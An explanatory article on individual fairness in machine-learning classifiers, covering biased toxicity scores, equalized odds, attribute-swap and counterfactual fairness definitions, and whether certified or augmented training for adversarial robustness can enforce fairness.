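# Data augmentation and certified training as routes to individual fairness

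## Background: unfair predictions and two ways to train against them

Individual fairness requires that similar individuals receive similar decisions. It applies to classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as loan applications or forum comments into categories. Two applicants who differ only in gender, or two comments that differ only in the religion they mention, should normally get the same answer. Classifiers that learn from data often fail this requirement. Researchers have two main ways to train for it. They can add altered examples to the training data, or they can minimise a proven limit on how much the output can change between similar inputs.

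In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) reported a clear example of this failure. They trained a neural network to estimate how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The network gave very different ratings to sentences that insult no one. It rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. It rated the same sentence 46% for Muslims, 28% for Jewish people and 4% for Christians.

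The network learned to associate the word "gay" with toxicity from about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) counted identity words in a similar collection of 127,820 training comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, while "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere. About 640 comments therefore contained "gay", and nearly 370 of those were toxic if the training data had the same share of toxic comments as the test data, 9.6%. On such data, a network that flagged every comment containing the word would be right more often than wrong.

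The problem persisted after these early models. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024, including Google's and OpenAI's. They replaced the names of minority groups in sentences with those of the corresponding majority groups and compared the scores. Most minority groups drew higher hate-speech scores than their majority counterparts. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ terms, and OpenAI's service showed the weakest overall bias. A likely reason, also found in the audit, is that in HateXplain, a widely available set of human-written posts, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral minority terms under study were labeled as hate speech.

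### Scores, losses and small changes to the input

A toxicity classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 and labels a text toxic if the score is above a decision threshold, which Garg and colleagues set at 0.5. At that threshold, changing "gay" to "straight" flips the label, but changing "Muslim" to "Christian" lowers the score from 0.46 to 0.04 and leaves the label at non-toxic.

Whether the second change harms anyone depends on how a website uses the scores. Both comments stay up if the site deletes everything above the threshold, but they take different places in the queue if it ranks comments by score for human review. Dixon and colleagues point out that the bias can work in a group's favour. If moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner.

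Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower a loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. Garg and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. For a harmless sentence, a toxicity score of 0.98 gives a loss of −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, while a score of 0.02 gives a loss of about 0.02.

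Training minimizes the average of these losses, which explains much of the problem. By the estimate above, only about 270 of Dixon's training comments used "gay" harmlessly. A loss of 3.9 on each would add less than 0.01 to the average over the whole collection. Each loss also depends on a single example. No term compares a sentence with its near-twin, so training does not directly penalize a 96-point gap between two such sentences.

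Networks compute with numbers, so a text classifier first replaces each word with a list of numbers, called its word embedding. The classifiers in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) start with 300 numbers per word. If we picture each list as a point in space, swapping one word for another moves the input from one point to another, and every later step of the calculation builds on that change.

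An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in a way that should not matter, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The best-known cases involve images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes a change to a picture, too small for a person to notice, that changed how GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified it. In text, the change is usually visible but harmless. Jia and colleagues give the example of a film review in which "best" becomes "better", "made" becomes "delivered" and "films" becomes "movies". Both versions express the same opinion to a reader, but a classifier may switch from positive to negative. The sentences about gay and straight people are a similar pair.

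That pair stands apart because the word that changes names a protected attribute, a feature such as gender, race or religion that should not change the decision. According to the textbook chapter *Classification*, United States law recognises race, sex (including sexual orientation), religion, disability status and place of birth. An attribute swap changes only the protected attribute, or the word that names it. In a table of loan applicants the attribute is a column, but in text somebody has to decide which words count. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, drew up their lists by hand, and the entry for "country" alone has 160 possible values.

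Deleting a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from the data often fails to prevent unfair predictions because other features carry the same information. *Classification* illustrates this with browsing history. A single website visit is a weak predictor of a person's gender, but many visits together can predict it well, so a classifier trained without the gender column can still infer gender from the other features.

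### Error rates and group fairness

Many fairness checks do not look at pairs of individuals at all. They look at group fairness, the equality of statistics between groups of people, and the usual statistics are two error rates. Take a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay. Its true positive rate is the share of approvals among applicants who would repay. Its false positive rate is the share of approvals among applicants who would default. (For a toxicity classifier "positive" means "flagged", so a false positive there is a harmless comment that the classifier marks as toxic.)

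Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that both rates should be equal across groups, a condition they named equalized odds. Write *Y* for the true outcome, *Ŷ* for the decision and *A* for the protected attribute, each taking the value 0 or 1. The condition is then

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0,\, Y=y\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1,\, Y=y\}, \qquad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

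The equation compares true positive rates when *y* = 1 and false positive rates when *y* = 0. A perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies it, but one that works well only for the majority does not.

Even with equal rates, a model can treat two people unequally when their files are otherwise identical. In an invented example, four people apply for loans, and all of them would repay.

| Applicant | Gender | Income | Debt | Would repay | Decision |
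|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | woman | 40,000 | 5,000 | yes | refused |
| Brian | man | 40,000 | 5,000 | yes | approved |
| Carol | woman | 60,000 | 20,000 | yes | approved |
| David | man | 60,000 | 20,000 | yes | refused |

The bank approves one of the two women and one of the two men, so the true positive rate is 50% in both groups. If the bank also refuses one defaulter of each gender, the false positive rate is 0% in both groups, and the bank satisfies equalized odds. Yet changing the gender on the form would reverse the decision for each of the original four applicants. Anna would have got her loan if the form had said "man", and David would have got his if it had said "woman".

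The error rates cannot reveal this, because they are calculated without income or debt. Hardt and colleagues accepted this limit deliberately. Their measure needs only the outcomes, decisions and group memberships, so an outsider can check it without seeing the model or the applicants' files, and nobody has to argue over which features should count. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) had earlier shown that a classifier can give groups the same share of favourable decisions while treating an individual in a blatantly unfair way. They asked instead that a classifier treat similar individuals similarly, which requires someone to define who counts as similar. Hardt and colleagues consider this hard in practice, and Dwork and colleagues call it one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

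Treating pairs equally does not guarantee equal error rates either. Suppose a lender ignores gender and approves everyone who earns more than 50,000. Changing an applicant's gender never changes the decision. But if most of the women who would repay earn less than 50,000 and most of the men who would repay earn more, the true positive rate will be higher for men. Garg and colleagues describe how a text classifier can meet one standard and fail the other. If two identity words occur in different kinds of sentence, a classifier can be right on every sentence in the data and wrong on every swapped version. Error rates don't count these mistakes because the swapped versions are not in the data.

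Recent measurements show the same separation in working systems. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four large language models to classify hate speech, using 421 sentence templates filled in with the names of seven groups. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people in the full test suite and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 mistakes about Black people involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and the suite contains such sentences for only some groups. The excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points when Wang and Song compared identical templates, because the raw rates had reflected differences in the test sentences as well as in how the model treated the groups.

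Another model, Hy4 Preview, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) of 96%, but changing only the name of the group changed its classification of 10.5% of the hateful templates. For example, it classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but the same sentence about women as personal dislike.

### Two training routes

In augmented training, developers copy training examples, alter the copies, keep the original labels and train on the enlarged collection in the usual way. For example, the harmless sentence "Some people are gay" would yield "Some people are straight", also labelled harmless. Developers can choose the alterations at random from those they allow, as in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). Zhang and colleagues instead search for pairs of examples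 on which a trained classifier gives different answers, and retrain it on what they find.

Certified training uses a perturbation set, the set of altered inputs that the classifier must classify the same way as the original. For each training example, the method computes an upper bound on the loss over that set, and training lowers the bound. A low enough bound gives a certificate, a proof that the classifier's answer stays the same on the whole set. Jia and colleagues used this method to train text classifiers to keep their answers the same when words are replaced with similar ones.

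Both routes aim to reduce the worst loss anywhere in the perturbation set. Augmented training uses the loss on individual altered copies, which is only a lower bound on the worst loss, so it can miss the one alteration that makes the classifier fail. Certified training uses a proven upper bound, so it can train against failures that could never occur, and it may be unable to certify a classifier that is in fact perfectly consistent.

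Whether training on examples of the wanted behaviour is enough, or the behaviour must be proved, depends largely on the size of the perturbation set. Garg and colleagues used a list of 50 identity words, so a comment containing one of those words has 49 altered versions. Anyone can run the classifier on all the versions, and if the answers agree, that proves the behaviour for that comment. Jia and colleagues let every word of a film review change independently, which gave the median review 10³¹ versions. A training set can hold only a tiny fraction of those and no test can run through them all, but a single calculated ceiling covers every version.

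However, the ceiling covers only the set that somebody wrote down, so the proof does not extend to any identity word the list leaves out. And if the list pairs "That's so gay" with "That's so straight", certified training will push the model to give both sentences the same answer, though Garg and colleagues argue that the right answers may differ.

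## Why individual fairness can be read as a form of adversarial robustness

Researchers developed certified training to protect classifiers against adversarial examples. Using it for individual fairness assumes that treating similar people alike is much the same task as resisting small, irrelevant changes to an input. Whether that is true depends on how one defines individual fairness and adversarial robustness.

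### Two definitions of individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues define fairness for classifiers that decide partly by chance. Such a classifier *M* gives each person *x* a set of probabilities *M(x)*, for example a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of refusal. One function, *d*, measures how different two people are for the purposes of the decision. Another, *D*, measures how different their probabilities are. The classifier is fair if, for every two people *x* and *y*,

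$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y).$$

With only two outcomes, the simplest choice of *D* is the gap between the two people's chances of approval. Suppose each difference of 1,000 in income adds 0.01 to the distance between two otherwise identical applicants. Applicants who earn 40,000 and 50,000 are then 0.1 apart, so their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

A lender that approves everyone with an income above 50,000 and refuses everyone else breaks the condition, because applicants earning 49,500 and 50,500 are only 0.01 apart but their chances of approval differ by 100 percentage points. To comply, the lender would have to raise the chance of approval gradually with income.

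Zhang and colleagues use a definition that suits ordinary classifiers, which output a label and involve no chance. An input *x* is a discriminatory sample if some attribute swap changes its label. More exactly, there must be another possible input *x′* that has the same value for every unprotected attribute, a different value for at least one protected attribute, and a different label. Write *S(x)* for the set that contains *x* and all its attribute swaps. A classifier *f* is individually fair if it has no discriminatory samples:

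$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible } x \text{ and every } x' \in S(x).$$

For the pairs it covers, this condition is stricter than one that tolerates small differences, because the label must not change at all. But it covers far fewer pairs, so applicants on 49,500 and 50,500 may get opposite decisions. It also allows changes in score that leave the label the same, such as the gap Garg and colleagues found between their sentences about Muslims and Christians.

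The swap definition is a special case of Dwork's, obtained by setting the distance to 0 between people who differ only in protected attributes and to 1 between all others. People at distance 0 must then get identical treatment, while a distance of 1 permits any difference, because two probabilities cannot be more than 1 apart. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes Dwork's definition as a generalization of the swap requirement. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) makes the same point with a hiring model, which does not directly use race to discriminate if it is fair under a metric that puts applicants who differ only in race at distance 0.

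### The argument for treating fairness as robustness

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, state the standard definition of robustness. A classifier *f* is robust at an input *x* if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\| \le \delta,$$

where δ is a small constant. The inputs within distance δ form a ball around *x*. For a picture, the ball might contain every version in which no pixel changes by more than a slight amount.

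Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the requirement in a more general form that also serves as a training goal. They let the developer specify a set *S* of permitted changes and look for the parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here *y* is the correct label of *x*, and *L* is the loss. The formula expresses the shared aim of augmented and certified training: to keep the worst-case loss over the permitted changes small.

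The case for reading fairness as robustness then takes three steps:

1. Robustness and individual fairness both require the same output over a whole set of inputs around a given one.
2. The developer is free to choose that set.
3. A classifier that satisfies the swap definition is therefore a robust classifier whose perturbation set is the set of attribute swaps.

Several authors accept some version of the view that individual fairness can be read as a form of adversarial robustness. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) treats the two terms as names used in different applications for structurally similar requirements. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes insensitivity to protected attributes as a "special form of robustness". Kim and colleagues disagree, calling individual fairness and adversarial robustness "fundamentally different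 properties".

### The same answer or the right answer

Robustness and fairness can differ in what they compare an output with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three criteria in the literature for when an altered input counts as a failure:

- **Prediction change:** its label differs from the classifier's own label for the original.
- **Corrupted instance:** its label differs from the correct label of the original.
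- **Error region:** its label differs from the correct label of the altered input itself.

The criteria disagree on some pairs of comments that a moderator might meet.

| Correct labels (original, altered) | Classifier's labels | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmless, harmless | toxic, toxic | no failure | failure | failure |
| harmless, harmless | harmless, toxic | failure | failure | failure |
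| toxic, harmless | toxic, harmless | failure | failure | no failure |

Individual fairness uses the prediction-change criterion, since neither of its definitions mentions a correct label. Kim and colleagues' definition of robustness uses the same criterion. Mądry and colleagues' training goal uses the corrupted-instance criterion instead, because its loss compares the model's prediction on each altered input with the correct label of the original.

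A lender that refuses everybody satisfies both definitions of individual fairness, but it fails Mądry's criterion on every applicant who would have repaid. Dwork and colleagues note that a fair classifier always exists because a classifier can treat everyone the same, and they use a separate loss function to choose a useful one.

A classifier that gives an input and all its swaps the original's correct label is robust at that input, and it is also fair there because the labels all match. A fair classifier isn't necessarily robust, since it can give every version the same wrong label. Augmented and certified training both use the original's label for the altered versions, so they aim at accuracy as well as fairness. This is useful because, if training rewarded only agreement, a classifier could succeed by giving every input the same label.

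Diochnos and colleagues show that the three criteria coincide if the classifier labels the original correctly and no permitted alteration changes the correct label. Both assumptions can fail when the alteration swaps one identity word for another. A classifier that flags "Some people are gay" violates the first because it mislabels the original. The second fails if "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" deserve different labels, and a classifier that labels both correctly is then unfair by the swap definition.

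For general use, Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region criterion, under which that classifier would pass. The criterion is hard to apply to people because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, altered inputs usually have no known labels. A bank can observe whether a woman repaid her loan, but not whether a man with an otherwise identical file would have.

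### A set that is not a small ball

Attribute swaps differ from the perturbations that most robustness research considers. Suppose a lender codes gender as 0 or 1 and scales income to run from 0 to 1. A ball of radius 0.1 around a woman with an income of 0.5 contains women who earn a little more or less than she does, and no men. A ball of radius 1 contains a man with her income, but it also contains women with every possible income, so a classifier that is robust on it must give them all the same decision.

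This is the core of Kim and colleagues' objection. They illustrate it with a small network that makes hiring decisions from an interview score of 1 to 5, a gender and 0 to 5 years of experience. It accepts both the man and the woman who have a score of 5 and five years' experience. It rejects both the man and the woman with a score of 1 and five years. The network treats each pair fairly, but no robustness check on a region that contains all four people could succeed, since they do not all get the same answer. (With a score of 1 and three years' experience, the network accepts the woman and rejects the man, so it does discriminate there.)

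Kim and colleagues also tried to get around the problem by merging two copies of the original network, one for each group, into a single network. They checked the merged network with α-β-CROWN, which they regard as the best available robustness verifier. It found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at proving networks fair.

The objection holds against balls and tools designed for them, but it does not refute the argument for the reduction, which doesn't require the set to have a particular shape. Jia and colleagues drew the word replacements they allowed in film reviews from a list of substitutes rather than a ball, and their work still counts as robustness research. For a single input, the set of swaps is easier to handle than a ball because it is usually small enough to try in full, while a ball contains infinitely many points.

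### Every possible input

Checking one applicant takes little computation, but a fair lender must treat every future applicant fairly. Kim and colleagues therefore separate local fairness, for one given input, from global fairness, over the whole input domain. *Fairify* (2022) makes this the main contrast with robustness, because a robustness check searches for violations near one input, while individual fairness needs a global guarantee. Nobody expects a robustness proof for every possible photograph. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, reported accuracy on test images under attack, which was over 89% for handwritten digits and 46% for a harder set of small photographs.

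Kim and colleagues' hiring example has only 60 possible applicants, who form 30 pairs. But an application form with 20 questions and ten possible answers to each has 10²⁰ possible versions, which is too many to enumerate.

However, robustness can also be global. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* distinguishes local from global robustness by the domain over which the requirement must hold. With a continuous feature such as income, no useful classifier is robust on a ball around every input, because some inputs always lie beside the boundary between approval and refusal. But a lender that ignores gender satisfies the swap definition everywhere, including at that boundary, so it is reasonable to ask for a global guarantee with swaps.

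To certify individual fairness, Yeom and Fredrikson adapted randomised smoothing, a robustness method that averages a model's predictions over random alterations of the input. The original method certifies a different radius for each input, but fairness in Dwork's sense imposes the same constraint on every pair of people, so they had to prove a new theorem.

Definitions of individual fairness also differ in which inputs they cover. Dwork and colleagues take the domain to be the set of real individuals, and explicitly not the potentially huge set of all encodings of individuals. Zhang and colleagues take every combination of attribute values, which is convenient for software but can include a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A proof over all combinations covers every real person, but a failed proof is harder to interpret because the counterexample may be someone who could not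 exist.

### Who decides that two inputs are alike

Robustness researchers normally choose perturbations that leave the correct answer unchanged. Mądry and colleagues say that the set of permitted changes to an image should capture perceptual similarity. They use small pixel changes as a stand-in and call for more comprehensive measures. Researchers can test such a choice by showing people the original and altered images and asking what they see.

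No such test can settle whether two loan applicants deserve the same decision. A lender might find that applicants of one gender repay more often than otherwise identical applicants of the other. The claim that the lender should ignore this difference is moral or legal, so more data would not refute it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects Dwork's definition with Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency", which likewise requires a prior view of which cases are alike. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) finds the definition appealing but says it leaves open the obvious question of what it means to be similar.

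Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the similarity metric or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that the metric should be public and open to continual refinement. Christina Ilvento's alternative, as Yeom and Fredrikson describe it, builds an approximate metric from human judgements about which of two people a third person resembles more. Yeom and Fredrikson themselves derive a metric from the model's behaviour so that people can judge whether the metric is reasonable.

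This choice can change whether a policy counts as fair. Dwork and colleagues note that some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups. A metric that includes this adjustment could place a disadvantaged student with 1,200 points at distance 0 from a student outside these groups with 1,250. It would place two students with 1,200 points further apart if only one came from such a group. If group membership is a protected attribute, the policy is discrimination under the swap definition whenever the added points change a decision. Under Dwork's definition, the policy can count as fair or unfair, depending on the metric.

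Swap lists for text involve similar judgements. Zhang and colleagues note that "black" and "white" may refer to race or to colour, and they could not separate the two meanings without labelling the texts by hand. Sexism can also involve pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress", and they consider it nearly impossible to list them all.

### FairProof's slice-by-slice reduction

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns the reduction into a working procedure. It considers a company, such as a bank, that wants to keep its model secret but still prove to each customer that they were treated fairly. The certificate is a number ε such that the model makes the same decision for the customer and everyone whose unprotected features lie within distance ε of the customer's, whatever their protected attributes.

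Yadav and colleagues get this set by giving protected features a weight of zero in the distance. The result is a ball in the unprotected features, with a copy for each combination of protected values. They then treat each copy, or slice, as an ordinary robustness problem:

1. Fix the protected attributes at one combination of values.
2. Find the distance from the customer's unprotected features to the nearest decision boundary on that slice.
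3. Repeat for every other combination, and take the smallest distance.

Yadav and colleagues measure the distances with GeoCert, an existing robustness algorithm. It works on networks that divide the input space into flat-sided regions and apply a linear formula within each. The algorithm starts in the customer's region and explores outwards, nearest side first, until it reaches a side that lies on the decision boundary. Yadav and colleagues measure the distance to the infinite plane containing each side rather than to the side itself. This can make the certificate too small but never too large, and it keeps the arithmetic simple enough for the cryptographic proof.

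For example, suppose a lender uses one ordinary feature *x* and one protected attribute *a*, which is 0 or 1, and approves anyone whose score *x* + 0.4*a* is at least 1. The boundary lies at *x* = 1 on the slice with *a* = 0 and at *x* = 0.6 on the slice with *a* = 1. Anyone with 0.6 ≤ *x* < 1 is a discriminatory sample, because the lender approves them if *a* = 1 and refuses them if *a* = 0.

| *x* | Decision and distance, *a* = 0 | Decision and distance, *a* = 1 | Smaller distance |
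|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | refused, 0.7 | refused, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | refused, 0.2 | approved, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | approved, 0.5 | approved, 0.9 | 0.5 |

At *x* = 1.5 the certificate is 0.5. The lender approves everyone with *x* between 1 and 2, whatever their value of *a*, so the certificate is correct.

At *x* = 0.8 the smaller distance is 0.2, but no certificate should exist, because the swap itself reverses the decision. Yadav and colleagues' published algorithm takes the minimum without comparing the labels on different slices, so it would return 0.2 here. The minimum is a valid certificate only where the labels agree. Running the classifier once on each swapped version of the customer is enough to check this.

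The size of the certificate reflects insensitivity to both the protected attribute and everything else, so a small value may just mean that a customer is close to the approval threshold. Suppose a second lender ignores *a* and approves anyone with *x* of at least 1. At *x* = 1.5 its certificate is 0.5, the same as that of the lender who gives a bonus for *a* = 1. At *x* = 1.01 its certificate is only 0.01, although it never discriminates by attribute.

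This complicates Yadav and colleagues' test of whether their certificate separates fair models from unfair ones. Because earlier work had found that overfitted models tend to be less fair, they varied weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. On 100 randomly chosen test inputs, the models they expected to be fairer had larger certificates. But networks with smaller parameters often react less to every feature, so the larger certificates may partly reflect ordinary robustness.

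### A form of robustness or a different test

Zhang and colleagues call individual fairness "a specific form of robustness according to its definition". They use this view to justify applying certified training, a robustness method, to their toxicity classifiers and comparing it with augmented training.

*fAux* (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a fairness test of that name, is more guarded. It compares the criterion for adversarial robustness with Dwork's fairness criterion and calls the two "nearly identical", but treats them as tests for different weaknesses. Robustness testing checks for vulnerability to anomalous or hostile inputs, while fairness testing checks for sensitivity to protected attributes.

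These positions are compatible. Zhang and colleagues' claim is about the definition, and it holds at any input when the perturbations are swaps and the criterion is agreement. Castiglione and colleagues address what a test detects, which depends heavily on the choice of perturbations.

In their experiments, they merged pairs of unrelated datasets to control how strongly the outcome depended on a protected variable, so they knew where a model trained on the merged data discriminated. One of the tests they compared measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in any feature, much as a robustness test does. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it ranks real cases of discrimination above the rest, was between 0.29 and 0.47 on the eight datasets.

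The fAux test trains a second model to predict the protected variable from the other features. It flags discrimination only when the changes that alter this prediction also alter the decision. One version scored above 0.8 on all eight datasets. The general test did badly because it also flags legitimate responses. For example, a lender that responds strongly to an applicant's debts is not necessarily discriminating.

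Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap when they searched for discriminatory samples in text. An ordinary adversarial attack changes a comment until its label flips, but the label of the version with the protected attribute swapped may flip too, so the two labels still match. A search that tracked both versions and tried to make their labels differ found about 22% more discriminatory samples than one standard attack and 18% more than another.

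Castiglione and colleagues' experiment also shows a limit of the swap definition. The models they tested never received the protected variable as an input, so there was no attribute to swap and none of the models could have a discriminatory sample in Zhang's sense. They could still discriminate through other features that the protected variable had influenced.

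## What counterfactual fairness asks beyond swapping an attribute

An attribute swap changes only the entry for gender, so it misses discrimination through features that gender has influenced, such as occupation or income. Counterfactual fairness changes those features as well. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with the features that group membership influences changed accordingly.

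### Computing a counterfactual

Working out what would have followed requires an account of what causes what. Kusner and colleagues use a structural causal model, which has three parts:

- background factors, which nothing else in the model causes and which usually go unrecorded
- observable variables, such as gender and income
- an equation for each observable variable that computes it from its causes

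Suppose a lender sees a financial rating *X* and a protected attribute *A*, which is 0 or 1. The rating reflects how reliable the applicant is with money, a background factor *U* that the lender cannot observe. Society also gives people with *A* = 1 an advantage of two points:

$$X = U + 2A.$$

Take an applicant with *X* = 3 and *A* = 1. Three steps give the file this person would have had with *A* = 0:

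1. **Infer the background factors.** Since 3 = *U* + 2, this applicant has *U* = 1.
2. **Change the attribute.** Set *A* to 0 and keep *U* at 1.
3. **Recompute what depends on it.** The rating becomes 1 + 0 = 1.

The result, *X* = 1 and *A* = 0, is the applicant's counterfactual twin. Swapping only the attribute would instead give *X* = 3 and *A* = 0. In this model, that file belongs to someone with *U* = 3, who is much more reliable with money than the applicant.

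For the formal definition, take a person whose file is (*x*, *a*). Write *Ŷ*(*a′*) for the decision this person would get after someone has set the attribute to *a′* and recomputed everything that depends on it. A classifier is counterfactually fair if

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}(a')=y \mid x, a\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}(a)=y \mid x, a\}$$

for every file (*x*, *a*), every decision *y* and every other value *a′* of the attribute. Both sides start from the same person's actual file. The definition uses probabilities because a file often leaves some doubt about *U*, so the first step may give a range of likely values instead of a single one. When the file determines *U* exactly and the classifier involves no chance, the condition is simply that a person and their twin get the same decision.

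### How the two conditions conflict

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the lender could use either of two rules. The first approves anyone whose *X* is at least 2. It doesn't use *A*, so swapping *A* never changes the decision. The second approves anyone whose *X* − 2*A* is at least 1. Since *X* − 2*A* equals the background factor *U*, this rule depends only on *U* and is counterfactually fair.

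| Rule | Applicant | After a swap | Counterfactual twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if *X* ≥ 2 | *X* = 3, *A* = 1: approved | *X* = 3, *A* = 0: approved | *X* = 1, *A* = 0: refused |
| Approve if *X* − 2*A* ≥ 1 | *X* = 2, *A* = 1: refused | *X* = 2, *A* = 0: approved | *X* = 0, *A* = 0: refused |

The first rule lets applicants with *A* = 1 keep an advantage that comes from the attribute. The second rule removes that advantage but must use the attribute to do it, so it fails the swap test.

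Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer in a similar position. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also drive red cars more often, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer predicts accidents from car colour alone, it overcharges that group. If it fits a linear regression to both colour and race, the regression subtracts the group's greater preference for red cars and recovers aggressiveness. In the lender's model, a regression that predicts *U* from *X* and *A* would likewise give *X* − 2*A*, and in both cases deleting the protected attribute would make a fair predictor unfair.

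This works only because race has no effect on accidents in the example. Kusner and colleagues contrast it with a university that predicts how well students will do after graduation, where discrimination against one gender affects that outcome. A regression on all the data would include the discrimination's effect in its predictions.

Meeting both conditions at once can leave a classifier with little information it can use. Suppose the lender's score is *bX* + *cA*, with weights *b* and *c*. Swapping an applicant's *A* from 0 to 1 changes the score by *c*, and moving to the twin changes it by *c* + 2*b*. Both changes are zero only if *b* and *c* are both zero, in which case the lender ignores the whole file.

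Kusner and colleagues prove that a classifier is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. If the lender has other information that includes such variables, a classifier that uses only them will also give the same decision whenever the attribute is swapped. But Kusner and colleagues expect many problems to have few such variables, if any.

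The two conditions coincide when the attribute affects nothing else that the classifier sees. The third step then has nothing to recompute, so the swapped file and the twin are identical.

The two conditions also coincide if people accept every indirect effect of the attribute. Kusner and colleagues discuss the University of California, Berkeley, where women tended to apply for courses with higher rejection rates. Someone who thinks applicants chose their courses freely may want to hold that choice fixed and object only to a direct effect of gender on admission. Kusner and colleagues therefore offer a second definition, in which the user specifies which causal paths are unfair. If only the direct path is unfair, the other features keep their actual values and the definition becomes the swap condition. Choosing between the two conditions thus involves judging which effects of gender or race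 a decision may rely on.

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam, race and sex. One fair model used an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge. Another used the part of each score that race and sex did not explain.

| Inputs | Typical error in predicted grade |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
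| All except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Unexplained part of each score | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair models had errors about 5% and 6% larger than those of the model with all features. The model without race and sex makes the same prediction when either attribute is swapped, but its predictions still shifted when Kusner and colleagues changed students' race in the causal model. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had only a weak effect on the scores. Kusner and colleagues generated the counterfactual students from their own causal model, so the experiment measures unfairness assuming that model is correct.

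### Putting the twin inside the perturbation set

If a perturbation set contains only attribute swaps, a certificate for it does not cover a person's counterfactual twin, the version of that person whose attribute is changed along with the features it causally affects. To certify counterfactual fairness, a developer can add the twin to the set.

When the causal model is exact, checking each twin takes one extra run of the classifier. But if the lender knows only that the attribute adds between 1.5 and 2.5 points to the rating, the twin of an applicant with *X* = 3 and *A* = 1 has *A* = 0 and a rating between 0.5 and 1.5. A proven bound on the classifier's output can cover every value in that range, which would be impossible to test one by one.

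The rule that approves anyone with *X* − 2*A* of at least 1 approves this applicant. It approves possible twins with ratings of at least 1 but refuses those with lower ratings, so no certificate is possible. For an applicant with *X* = 4, the twin's rating lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The rule approves every twin in that range, which proves that the decision is counterfactually fair if the effect is between 1.5 and 2.5. If the true effect were 3.5, the twin's rating would be 0.5 and the lender would refuse them despite the certificate.

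*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a proof that relies on a similar condition. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The method combines the scores used to build this set across all values of the protected attribute, so a person and their counterfactual twin get the same set. The proof assumes an invertible causal model, meaning that a person's observed data determine the background factors exactly.

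In *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) extend the perturbation set beyond the twins. They replace each unprotected feature with its background factor and measure the distance between people using these factors, counting differences in the protected attribute as zero. A causal adversarial perturbation is any change that keeps a person within a chosen distance of their original position. For small distances, the set consists of a small region around the person and another around each twin.

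For the applicant with *X* = 3 and *A* = 1, who has *U* = 1, a distance of 0.5 allows *U* to vary from 0.5 to 1.5. The set contains people with *A* = 1 and ratings from 2.5 to 3.5, and people with *A* = 0 and ratings from 0.5 to 1.5. The second range is the same as in the lender's example, but there it reflected the lender's uncertainty about the twin's rating, while here that rating is known and the range covers people slightly different from the twin.

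Ehyaei and colleagues then use this distance in Dwork's definition of fairness. Twins are at distance 0, so they must get the same treatment. People close to either twin must get similar treatment, which gives a form of robustness.

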